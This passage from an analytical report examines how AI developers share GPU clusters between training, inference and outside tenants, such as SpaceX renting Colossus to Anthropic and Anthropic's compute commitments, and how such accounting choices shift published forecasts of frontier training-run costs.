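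OnlyCFO questions whether any of these margins should leave out research. A traditional software company can sell a product for years after developing it, whereas Anthropic has to keep replacing its models. Moving half of Anthropic's research and development spending into its cost of revenue would reduce the margin for the first half of 2026 from 85% to about 55%. OnlyCFO chose the 50% share arbitrarily, to show how sensitive the margin is.

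A company's operating result and cash flow don't depend on how it divides its fleet's cost, so they are better evidence of whether it can afford its research, but they don't show what a single training run cost. In the 1,000-chip example, a run that used all the researchers' capacity for a month would cost $7 million or $4 million, depending only on how the company charged its customers.

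## Chips bought or rented out for other users

Company accounts rarely show who would have to pay for a cluster if some of its users left. Contracts are better evidence because they specify how long a customer must keep paying. Some contracts show cost sharing or revenue funding, but under others the developer still pays for all of the hardware and just owes the money to the cluster's owner instead of a bank or a chip maker.

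### SpaceX rents to a competitor

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its Grok models. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* reports that the site was in full operation by December 2024. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. In May it rented the whole of this first site, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, along with some of the newer Colossus II. According to the passage that Willison quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, and either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

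Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the payments would be spread over three years. Musk, however, described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. On those terms, Anthropic could leave after nine months, having paid about $11 billion minus the early discount.

The two companies then enlarged the deal several times. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that the maximum Anthropic could pay rose to $84.5 billion in a confidential draft of its prospectus and $120.5 billion in the version published in October. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, in December 2026. Neither side can cancel one contract until January 2027 or the other until March 2027, and both require 90 days'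 notice, so they could end in late April and late June at the earliest. SpaceX can count on at most about $22 billion from December until those dates.

The rent is high compared with what the hardware probably cost. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. In Zeoli's example, an H100 and its share of the server, network and storage cost $40,000. At that price, that much hardware would cost $12 billion, while the original rent was $15 billion a year. This comparison exaggerates SpaceX's profit, because the rent also paid for part of Colossus II and for power, buildings and staff. Still, Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium. At $3 an hour each, $15 billion would rent about 570,000 H100-equivalents for a year, nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 1.

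The tenants soon improved the results of SpaceX's AI division. In the first quarter of 2026, the division lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* reports that $7.72 billion, or 76% of the whole company's capital spending, went into AI infrastructure that quarter. By the third quarter, the division's revenue had reached about $7.56 billion, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, and Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) reports that the division made its first profit.

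One customer, which a source identified to Bloomberg as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter. SpaceX's revenue for 2025 was $18.7 billion. If the third quarter of 2025 was typical of that year, growth of 161% implies revenue of about $12.2 billion a year later, and Anthropic's share would be about $4.2 billion. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $920 million a month, which would add $2.8 billion if it rented for the full quarter. By these rough estimates, the two customers brought in about nine-tenths of the AI division's revenue, while Grok and the social network X brought in very little.

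xAI is sharing the cost of Colossus 1 by renting it out. It had the machines for about a year and a half, or 28% of a five-year life, and Anthropic is paying for the months that follow. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Anthropic is using the capacity to serve paying subscribers, so Claude's customers are helping to pay for machines that xAI bought to train a competing model.

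But xAI's investors financed the site before it had a tenant. The rent lowers the cost of the earlier Grok models in hindsight, but it could have made them affordable at the time only if investors were already counting on renting the site out.

Grok 5 differs because it trains at Colossus II on chips that SpaceX has kept for itself. Those chips would cost just as much if Anthropic left, so Anthropic's rent mainly funds the run. SpaceX could still share the cost of the chips by renting them out after the run. In its prospectus, as quoted by WIRED, the company calls combining training and renting a "dual monetization strategy" and says it has enough capacity for both.

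Keeping chips for Grok is expensive when tenants pay this much. A 100-day training run on a block of GPUs like the one Google rents would cost SpaceX about $3 billion in lost rent. But the short notice period lets SpaceX take back a large cluster when it wants to train a bigger model. In November 2026, Musk responded to an unconfirmed report that Anthropic would leave by mid-2027. He said SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite to happen.

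SpaceX can accept such uncertain rent partly because it has other income. Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers, and pointed to SpaceX's rocket launches and its satellite internet service, Starlink. Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025. Its customers don't use the AI chips, so their payments count as revenue funding for the data centers.

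### Meta's doubled order

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained in an April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast why Meta had so many H100s. Reels, its short-video service, had begun recommending videos from accounts that people didn't follow, so it had to choose among hundreds of millions of items instead of thousands. Meta lacked the GPUs to catch up with TikTok as fast as Zuckerberg wanted. He decided to order enough for Reels and Meta's other feeds, then double the order to have capacity for something the company couldn't yet foresee. He expected that use to involve training large models, but thought they would probably be for recommending content.

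Meta later trained its Llama 3 language model on H100s. Zuckerberg's account suggests that Llama did not use capacity left over from Reels, because Reels needed its half of the order and Meta bought the other half on top of that. He also described two clusters, each with more than 20,000 GPUs, that Meta had built to train its large models. The chips in those clusters would have cost the same if Reels had closed.

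The purchase is therefore mainly an example of revenue funding, since advertising paid for chips that Meta had no definite use for. Reels still made it less risky, because the recommendation systems could probably have used some of the extra GPUs if no new use had turned up. Meta therefore stood to lose less than a company with only a language model to train. However, this account is a chief executive's recollection of a decision that turned out well, and we can't learn from it how Meta would have used the chips if the decision had turned out badly.

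Epoch AI cites outside estimates that Meta split its compute about equally between recommendation systems and frontier AI in mid-2025. It also guesses that better recommendations could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta. With an equal split, recommendations would bear about half of the fleet's cost, but they may also have half the chips to themselves. Unless Meta moves chips between the two uses, the frontier AI half costs as much as it would at a separate company, apart from any bulk discount.

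Since late 2025 Meta has also signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Its own fleet, roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, was evidently not enough for its plans.

### How Google and Microsoft divide their fleets

Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in 2025 that the company expected to give about half of its computing capacity to its cloud business. In February 2026, Google forecast that the cloud business would get just over half of the company's machine-learning compute that year. Epoch AI, which collected both statements, notes that Google's cloud business includes companies' use of Google's own Gemini models. Outside customers' own work therefore takes up less than half of the fleet, though how much less is unclear.

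Google develops its TPUs, data centers and networks once and spreads the expense over its own models, search and advertising systems, and cloud customers. This shows cost sharing across the fleet as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about any one training run, because a company can plan an even split for the year by giving each business its own buildings. Some of the cloud customers, including Anthropic, also train frontier models, so their need for chips could fall at the same time as Google's.

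Microsoft has been more specific about which of its businesses get GPUs first. Amy Hood, its finance chief, told analysts in January 2026 that new GPUs go first to Microsoft's own Copilot products and then to its research teams, and that Azure, its cloud service, gets the rest. Azure grew 39% in the latest quarter, and Hood said it would have grown more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs installed in the previous two quarters.

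Hood's statement is direct evidence of opportunity cost, since outside customers would have taken the chips and Microsoft gave up that cloud revenue to supply its own products and researchers. But she was describing where Microsoft sends new GPUs, and she called these long-term decisions, so her statement is not evidence that Microsoft moves installed chips back and forth.

R&D World reports that a Microsoft executive put the company's investment in its alliance with OpenAI at over $100 billion, including operating costs. If the rent OpenAI pays Microsoft covers the full price of the machines, OpenAI saves nothing and only owes Microsoft instead of another creditor. OpenAI saves money if Microsoft recovers part of the price from Azure's other customers, or accepts a loss because it owns a stake in OpenAI.

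### How much demand there is from others

Outside users can share the cost of frontier developers' hardware only if they want a comparable amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates what five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
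| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is based on its own disclosures of how much power its data centers draw. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are less certain because their parent companies don't publish how they divide their fleets.

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but not all of them were running. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were in use, and the five developers had 38% of them. If installation takes two quarters, 12 million were in use and their share was 51%. Epoch AI, using slightly earlier estimates, judged that the five together probably had less than half. Their share of the 16 million would be 27% if all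 five estimates were at the bottom of their intervals and 55% if all were at the top, though errors in the same direction for all five are unlikely.

The world's other AI chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, freely available models and software for fields such as biology and robotics. Outside demand is therefore about as large as the frontier developers' own use. But most of these users already have chips, and they may not want a cluster that a developer has finished training on.

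Frontier developers' compute is also growing faster than everyone else's. OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at those rates. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The developers would then have few outside users to share the hardware with and would have to rely on their own customers to fill it. Epoch AI doesn't expect such growth to continue for long without dramatic changes to the economy.

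### What a tenant still has to pay

Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by mid-2026, Tom's Hardware reports. In November, its purchase and lease commitments together totaled $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

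Anthropic may not have to pay all of this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), about $213.8 billion of the slightly lower total published a week earlier was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. The SpaceX contracts are the only large ones that Anthropic can end just because it no longer needs the capacity. Nscale and Lambda in the table are specialist cloud companies.

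| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only in case of default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Until July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from January or March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Until April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
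| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Until May 2033 | After a serious breach, or if capacity doesn't arrive |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After a serious breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | After a serious breach or missed deliveries; for most of it, also if Lambda can't secure a building in time |

Suppliers have taken on several risks, since they have to raise the capital, find power and finish the buildings on time. Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. For a group of new data centers, funds managed by the Australian investment firm Macquarie and the Singaporean state fund GIC will own the sites and provide most of the equity, and Anthropic will be the main tenant.

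Anthropic still bears most of the risk that demand falls. As Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, while its own customers can leave at any time. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total due by the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. The part due after the first year averages about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times the same annualized revenue.

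Anthropic has enough cash to make the first year's payments even without any revenue. Later payments depend on continued growth or new investors.

Of these arrangements, the Broadcom leases are closest to buying the chips with borrowed money, except that Anthropic owes the lessor instead of a lender. The leases last five years, about as long as companies usually expect servers to be useful, so most of what the chips will ever earn has to come from Anthropic's rent. Anthropic can spread the cost across its own uses, as an owner could, but no other company pays part of it under the lease.

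UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, describes one of these arrangements. In a $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company can sell the equipment. If the sale brings in less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion, leaving a loss of $13.75 billion.

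An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considers Google's TPUs, which Broadcom makes, harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer companies can use them. A lender therefore can't rely on other users to take over the chips and wants Broadcom's guarantee instead. If the chips were more widely used, rent from a new user would provide some of that protection.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic money for the rent by accepting convertible notes for up to $42 billion of its quarterly lease payments. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Three other suppliers, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, joined Broadcom among the investors in a $26 billion private share sale alongside the public offering.

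Money raised this way comes from investors and lenders, even when they are also suppliers. It can pay for a training run even if no customer has covered any of the hardware's cost. If Anthropic uses the notes to pay its rent, it still owes Broadcom that sum plus interest, unless Broadcom takes shares instead.

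## Whether the same machines can train and serve

The cost of a cluster can be split between training and inference only if the cluster can switch between them. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports that the company has built software to distribute work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. But Anthropic could run a single pool and still keep some clusters on training and others on inference all year.

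### What each job needs

In a large training run, thousands of chips work together on one model. They typically process different batches of data, combine their results, update the model and then start the next step at the same time. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so the links between chips have to be fast. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. Companies such as Google, Meta and xAI have built training clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips.

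A training run needs its chips for weeks or months, but it can be paused briefly because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state from which training can resume. *ModelLess* (2026), which presents a system for sharing GPUs among inference services, notes that training jobs typically tolerate interruptions of minutes.

Inference consists of many separate requests. For each one, the chips first process the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generate the answer one token at a time. For each token, they have to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Customers are waiting, so a service that loses its chips has to be running again within seconds.

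The company also needs enough chips for its busiest moments. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plots a day of traffic recorded by Microsoft in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. In one five-minute stretch, the busiest second had 4.2 times the average for that stretch.

Each request needs only one group of chips, so a developer can spread its serving fleet over several cities. It can divide a training cluster into serving groups later, but it can't easily join serving groups in different cities into one training cluster. A developer that wants to use the same hardware for both training and serving therefore has to build for training and find inference work that uses the cluster well.

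Inference can now use even the expensive network. DeepSeek's *Day 6* describes how the company serves V3 and its reasoning model R1. The group of machines that generates text spans 18 nodes (servers with eight GPUs each), or 144 GPUs. Each layer of these models contains 256 specialized parts, called experts, and only eight of them process any one token. DeepSeek spreads the experts over many GPUs and gathers enough requests to keep them busy, so the GPUs constantly exchange data. Still, 144 GPUs is only 7% of the number that trained V3.

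### Lending servers at night

The simplest way to share a fleet is by time of day. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, studied this when it still trained mainly on Nvidia V100s and ran inference mainly on weaker T4s. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Aryl* that inference chips often stood idle while training jobs waited an average of more than 50 minutes to start. In one inference cluster of about 4,000 GPUs, the share handling at least one request fell from 95% at the evening peak to 42% before dawn.

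Aryl is a scheduler that lends whole inference servers to training jobs. The inference cluster determines how many servers to lend, based on predicted traffic, and when to take them back. Some training jobs can add workers on the borrowed servers and remove those workers later. When the inference cluster reclaims servers, Aryl removes these extra workers first, which slows their jobs without stopping them. If that doesn't free enough servers, Aryl tries to return the ones that will interrupt the fewest jobs. An interrupted job without a checkpoint has to start from the beginning, and many of ByteDance's jobs had no checkpoints.

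The team built a 64-GPU prototype and simulated 15 days of work on 3,544 training GPUs and 4,160 inference GPUs. Average waiting time fell by a factor of 1.53 and completion time by a factor of 1.50, and GPU usage rose by up to 26.9%. In *Lyra*, a revised version of the paper, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) report slightly smaller gains, with completion time falling by a factor of 1.48 and usage rising by 25%. Both sets of figures combine the effects of lending and of letting jobs grow and shrink.

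These results are weak evidence about frontier training runs. At most 21% of ByteDance's training jobs could run on any type of GPU, so most could not have used a borrowed T4. The large jobs that could vary their number of workers lasted 14.2 hours on average.

DeepSeek's problem is simpler because it serves its models on H800s, the same type of chip it used to train V3. It published its description on 1 March 2025, as Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* confirms. During the day, when demand is high, it runs inference on all its nodes, presumably all those available to the service. At night it moves some of them to research and training.

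In the 24 hours to noon on 28 February 2025, DeepSeek's inference occupied 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. The difference of 51.25 nodes is 18% of the peak fleet, equivalent to 410 GPUs free all day. DeepSeek values an H800 at $2 an hour, so the freed time was worth about $19,700 that day, compared with $87,072 for the time inference used.

Most of the nodes' free time would come at night. If inference had used all 278 nodes for 16 hours, about 154 of them (1,230 GPUs) would have been free for the other eight hours. But DeepSeek reports figures for only one day and doesn't specify what research or training it ran on the free nodes.

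The same calculation gives larger shares for the ByteDance cluster and the Microsoft traffic:

| Service and period | Measure | Peak | Average | Share of peak capacity free on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, one week in October 2020 | GPUs handling at least one request | 95% | About 65% | 32% |
| DeepSeek, one day in February 2025 | Nodes assigned to inference | 278 | 226.75 | 18% |
| Microsoft, one day | Requests per minute | 1.7 times the average | – | 41% |

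The three measures differ. DeepSeek may keep more nodes on inference at night than it needs, while the other two figures assume that a company could release every chip as soon as traffic fell. The ByteDance data also come from a week that was a national holiday in China.

If a developer's training cluster were as large as its peak serving fleet, borrowing serving machines at DeepSeek's rate would add 18% to its training and research capacity. That is useful, but far less than the gain from using a training cluster to serve customers for most of its life.

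Chips that come and go every day would also be hard to use for a large final run. Li and colleagues point out that changing the number of workers can require new training settings, because simply processing more data at each step can make a model learn less well. Smaller experiments fit into a night more easily, and they use most of a developer's research compute. Moving them to borrowed machines could free time on the main cluster for the final run.

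### Moving older clusters to inference

A developer can also train on new chips and serve customers with them later. The chips rarely switch between the two jobs, so a day spent reconfiguring the cluster is a small loss.

Colossus 1 is a very large example. xAI built the site to train Grok but now leases it out, and Anthropic serves customers from it while Grok 5 trains at the newer Colossus II. This shows that a site built for training can later be used for inference, though one company's lease doesn't establish that developers usually plan their clusters this way.

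Older chips are sometimes better used for training, though. *TIDE* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 was 6.76 times as fast as AMD's older MI250 at inference but only 2.44 times as fast at training. Moving an H100 from inference to training therefore gives up 2.8 times as much inference for each unit of training gained as moving an MI250. On these figures, a company with both chips should use the MI250s for training and the H100s for inference.

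TIDE uses this difference to speed up inference. It trains a small draft model that guesses the next few tokens, which a larger model then checks. Once the draft model had been trained, using four MI250s for this training and eight H100s for inference produced 1.08 to 1.22 times as much output as using all 12 chips for inference. The two kinds of chip come from different manufacturers, so age isn't the only difference between them. But a draft model is small enough to train on one server, while a frontier run needs thousands of linked chips and has to finish before its design is out of date. That favors new chips for frontier training, even if they would also be excellent at inference.

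### Reinforcement learning on serving chips

Reinforcement learning offers a third way to share machines, because much of the work is inference used to generate attempts at tasks, called rollouts. In tests by Gao and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, rollouts took over 70% of training time when models learned to act over several steps.

Different attempts can run on separate machines, and a few seconds' delay does no harm. A developer can therefore generate the attempts on serving chips with spare capacity while a tightly linked cluster updates the model.

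ROSE keeps the customers' model and the model in training on the same GPUs. Customers' requests have priority, so rollouts get less memory and computing time when traffic rises. After each update, the training cluster has to send the new parameters to the serving machines. Sending all of them took up to 145 seconds in one test, even over a fast link, so ROSE sends only the parameters that have changed. Since more than 95% stay the same from one step to the next, the transfer takes less than 20 seconds over a much slower connection.

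With up to 48 training GPUs and 64 serving GPUs, ROSE trained models 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as systems with a fixed set of chips, while still meeting its response-time targets for customers. Some of that speedup came from using more GPUs, which is the purpose of sharing, since the company had already bought the extra GPUs to serve customers.

Developers can also use spare chips at cloud companies. *RLBoost* (2025) assigns rollouts to pairs of H100s that the provider can take back at any time, and updates the model on one or two reserved servers with eight H100s each. *Spotlight* (2026) reports that such interruptible GPUs cost 71.5% less than reserved ones, so the same money buys 3.5 times as many hours. Interruptible GPUs tend to be scattered across many servers with slow links between them, so they suit rollouts but not model updates.

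The borrowed chips can still sit idle while the model updates. *RollArt* (2025) describes how to avoid this by continuing rollouts with a slightly older version of the model during the update. This keeps the chips busier, but the model then learns from the older version's attempts.

Other systems, such as *DeltaServe* (2026) and *MOLT* (Lee, 2026), use spare serving capacity to fine-tune only a small set of parameters. When traffic rises, MOLT gives memory back to inference piece by piece instead of abandoning the whole training step. It completed 1.9 to 3.3 times as much fine-tuning as systems that discard the step, while meeting its response-time target for at least 99.7% of requests.

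No public evidence appears to show that a leading developer generates its rollouts on the machines that serve its customers. DeepSeek may do so at night, but the phrase "research and training" is too broad to confirm it. The engineering tests show that the method works on small groups of GPUs. It could not replace the large cluster needed for pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from existing data.

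### Chips that suit only one job

Lohn and Musser noted in 2022 that many of the accelerators in data centers were better suited to low-power inference than to high-performance training. This is one reason their estimate of the chips available for training was probably too high.

Lohn and Musser described inference as much simpler than training and said it typically used fewer specialized accelerators. ByteDance's T4s support this remark. They also weaken OpenAI's 2018 argument that companies could switch their many inference chips to training, since a fleet of T4s would have been a poor substitute for a training cluster of the same size. But by 2025 the remark was a poor description of DeepSeek's fleet, because serving V3 took the same type of GPU as training it, in groups of up to 144.

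Some companies still have good reason to buy different chips for different work. RollArt recommends separate pools of hardware for reinforcement learning and compares two Nvidia GPUs. One costs 2.85 times as much as the other but does 6.7 times as much arithmetic. The cheaper chip can be a good purchase for generating text, where speed often depends on memory, but a developer that later used it for training would pay about 2.4 times as much for the same computation.

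### Why idle capacity often stays idle

Utilization figures measure different things, so they can make a fleet look emptier than it is. ByteDance counted a GPU as busy if it was handling any request. Gao and colleagues measured how much of each chip was working. They replayed a day of real requests on eight H800s and found that inference used an average of 18.9% of the chips' processing units and 14.3% of their memory. They chose the model and the number of GPUs, so a real fleet could use much more of its chips, but the result shows how a GPU that is always handling requests can still have unused capacity.

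*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a review that put typical GPU utilization at companies including Alibaba, SenseTime and Microsoft between 25% and 50%. It also cites a survey of more than 23,000 business computing clusters, where utilization averaged 5%. Few of those businesses train large models, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to how frontier developers use their chips.

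Much of this capacity is hard to reassign. A study of Alibaba's clusters found that free GPUs sometimes lacked matching CPUs, sat too far apart on the network, or belonged to users who had reserved more than they needed. A scheduler can solve some of these problems. *Kant* (2025) presents one that manages training and inference jobs together and reduces the number of partly used servers, which leaves more whole servers free for large jobs.

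Distance is harder to fix. Gao and colleagues report that companies may keep their serving clusters in separate data centers, connected to the training site at 10 to 200 gigabits per second. In ByteDance's test cluster, the network between individual servers already ran at 100 gigabits per second. A link shared by two whole sites can carry rollouts and occasional model updates, but not the constant exchange of data in a large training run.

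Reclaiming a GPU from rollouts and reloading the customers' model also takes tens of seconds, according to Gao and colleagues. That delay hardly matters if the chip changes jobs twice a day, but it is far too long when traffic can double from one second to the next. A company that wants to use brief lulls in traffic has to keep both models in memory, as ROSE does, or hold some chips in reserve.

Some operators don't switch machines between training and serving. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a supercomputing center that permanently assigns a fixed group of nodes to inference, even though demand falls at night. This makes the service easier to run but, according to the paper, leaves nodes underused.

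Customer requests can also fill the idle hours, especially at a company like Anthropic that has more demand than it can serve. Chips may still be idle at 4 a.m. even if there is a shortage at noon, but a company can move some demand to quieter hours. DeepSeek charges less at night, and ModelLess uses spare GPUs for batch requests, which customers are willing to wait for. Those requests take hours that could have gone to research, but they also help pay for the hardware.

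## How much the accounting changes affordable run size

Sharing hardware can multiply the size of the run that a fixed budget covers, but it delays a predicted stall only briefly. Lohn and Musser priced computation at about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. At that price, the $13.25 billion they quote for the search for the Higgs boson buys a run of 29 million petaFLOPS-days, and at half the price it buys 59 million. But on their trend the cost of the largest run doubles every 3.4 months, so at half the price the largest run would reach $13.25 billion only 3.4 months later.

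The same reasoning works for any correction. If costs grow by a constant factor each year, dividing the price of a run by a correction factor, or multiplying the spending ceiling by it, delays the stall by:

delay in years = log(correction factor) ÷ log(yearly cost growth)

| Correction factor | Cost grows 11.5-fold a year, as on Lohn and Musser's trend | Cost grows 3.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's current figure | Cost grows 2.4-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues found |
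|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 months | 6.6 months | 9.5 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 22 months | 32 months |
| 20 | 15 months | 29 months | 41 months |

The formula doesn't include the original ceiling, so a given correction adds the same delay whether the forecaster compares a run with a fusion laboratory or with all of US GDP.

### The correction each forecast needs

Lohn and Musser used public cloud prices, but renting cost about twice as much as owning in Cottier and colleagues' sample. Halving the cost delays the date when a run costs as much as the Higgs search from May to September 2023, and the date when it costs more than US GDP from June to September 2026. Even this small delay may be too long, because Lohn and Musser also assumed that chips run at full speed, which underestimated costs by a factor of two to three. With both corrections, their dates either stay the same or come about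 two months earlier.

Carey had already discounted for shared hardware, so his forecast needs little correction. If he had counted the full $35 million that AlphaGo Zero's hardware reportedly cost, his dates would have come seven to nine months earlier. If he had used Epoch AI's later estimate of $1.5 million, which is probably too low, they would have come 11 to 14 months later, and the stall he predicted for companies would have fallen between early 2023 and spring 2024.

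Cotra's forecast and Epoch AI's 2023 forecast spread the price of hardware over two years. On that schedule, a 100-day run accounts for 13.7% of its cluster's price. Cottier and colleagues' formula gives 8.8% to 10.9% for a new cluster, depending on how fast chips lose value, so the two-year schedule overstates the cost by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. This small factor equals 8 to 15 months of growth in Cotra's projection, where spending doubles only every two years, and it would move Epoch AI's best guess of 2040 by 6 to 11 months.

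A factor of 20 is right only if the forecaster charged one run the full acquisition cost of its hardware. Heim may have done this when he warned that hardware for one model could cost more than US GDP by the mid-2030s, if he meant the full price of the machines. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, charging the run only its share of that price would move his date to the late 2030s.

### Charging the experiments to the run

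A forecaster can also correct in the opposite direction, by counting the cost of experiments. Lohn and Musser explicitly limited their analysis to the training process, but a developer can't produce a frontier model without paying for experiments. In Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, total research compute cost 4.4 to 10.4 times as much as the final runs. If a forecaster counts all of that cost toward the model, Lohn and Musser's dates come 7 to 11 months earlier. If the developer also owns its hardware and gets compute at half the cloud price, the dates still come 4 to 8 months earlier.

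This correction suits the ceilings that Lohn and Musser chose. The budgets for Apollo and the Higgs search paid for tests and failures as well as the final result, so the fair comparison is with the whole cost of developing a model. Carey's $10 million for AlphaGo Zero already included earlier experiments, so his forecast doesn't need this correction.

Experiments also shrink the savings from sharing. In the $1 billion cluster example, sharing makes the affordable 100-day run 14.6 times as large. But if every 100 days of final runs come with 900 days of other research, as at OpenAI in 2024, the research program occupies the cluster for 1,000 days and other users pay for at most 460. The factor then falls to 1.46. An increase of that size equals less than two months of growth on Lohn and Musser's trend, or about five months at 2.4-fold a year.

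### Larger errors than the accounting

Lohn and Musser's assumed growth rate distorted their dates far more than their assumed prices did. They used a doubling time of 3.4 months, or growth of about 11.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI has found fivefold annual growth since 2020. The table starts from their figure of $450 million for the largest run at the end of 2021 and changes their assumptions.

| Assumption | Largest run costs as much as the Higgs search | Largest run costs more than US GDP |
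|---|---|---|
| As published, at constant prices | May 2023 | June 2026 |
| Half the price | September 2023 | September 2026 |
| One-twentieth of the price | August 2024 | September 2027 |
| Original price, but cost grows 3.5-fold a year | September 2024 | Late 2030 |
| Cost grows 3.5-fold a year from $45 million | Mid-2026 | Autumn 2032 |

Correcting the growth rate alone delays the GDP date by more than four years, while halving the price delays it by about three months. Even the factor of 20, which Lohn and Musser's prices don't justify, delays it by only 15 months.

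The lower starting point adds almost two more years, because the most expensive run of 2021 probably cost less than $45 million, according to a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI. Part of the gap between that figure and Lohn and Musser's $450 million comes from accounting, since Epoch AI counted only a share of the hardware's cost toward each run. Much of the rest comes from the trend line, which was already too high when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The line was then at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days, over five times what GPT-3 had used.

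Lohn and Musser also underestimated how quickly computation would become cheaper. At the speed they assumed, their $2 billion model with 100 trillion parameters would have taken about 4.9 million petaFLOPS-days. xAI, a private company, used about 5.8 million to train Grok 4, yet Epoch AI estimates that the run cost only $490 million, about a quarter of the sum Lohn and Musser had described as within the means of a nation-state.

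Grok 4 cost about a fifth as much per operation as Lohn and Musser expected. Each of its chips did about 3.5 times as much arithmetic per second as the A100s in their calculation, and a chip-hour cost about $2 instead of $2.94, a further factor of 1.5. That 1.5 includes any savings from better accounting, along with discounts and the fall in market rents, so faster chips lowered the cost of the run much more than accounting did. On Lohn and Musser's trend, though, even a fivefold drop in price offsets only eight months of growth.

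### The trend broke, but large runs kept growing

Lohn and Musser predicted that the 3.4-month doubling would soon end. They also expected future progress in AI research to depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute.

They were right about the trend. On their trend line, the largest run of July 2025 would have taken about 5.6 billion petaFLOPS-days, roughly a thousand times as many as Grok 4, the largest run with a published estimate. The line had passed Grok 4's size in September 2022, almost three years earlier. Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a worse prediction. Carey notes that in 2018 Brockman told a US House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years on existing hardware technology. That would have meant a run of about 270 million petaFLOPS-days by mid-2023, some 46 times the size of Grok 4.

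Lohn and Musser's broader expectation of a turn away from compute fared badly. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 4.2-fold growth a year over five years. Across frontier language models, Epoch AI finds that compute doubles every 5.2 months, so the doubling time has lengthened by only about half. The difference compounds to a factor of about 66 over five years, but compute is still growing about fivefold a year. However, Lohn and Musser thought that growth would probably slow rather than stop abruptly, and it did slow.

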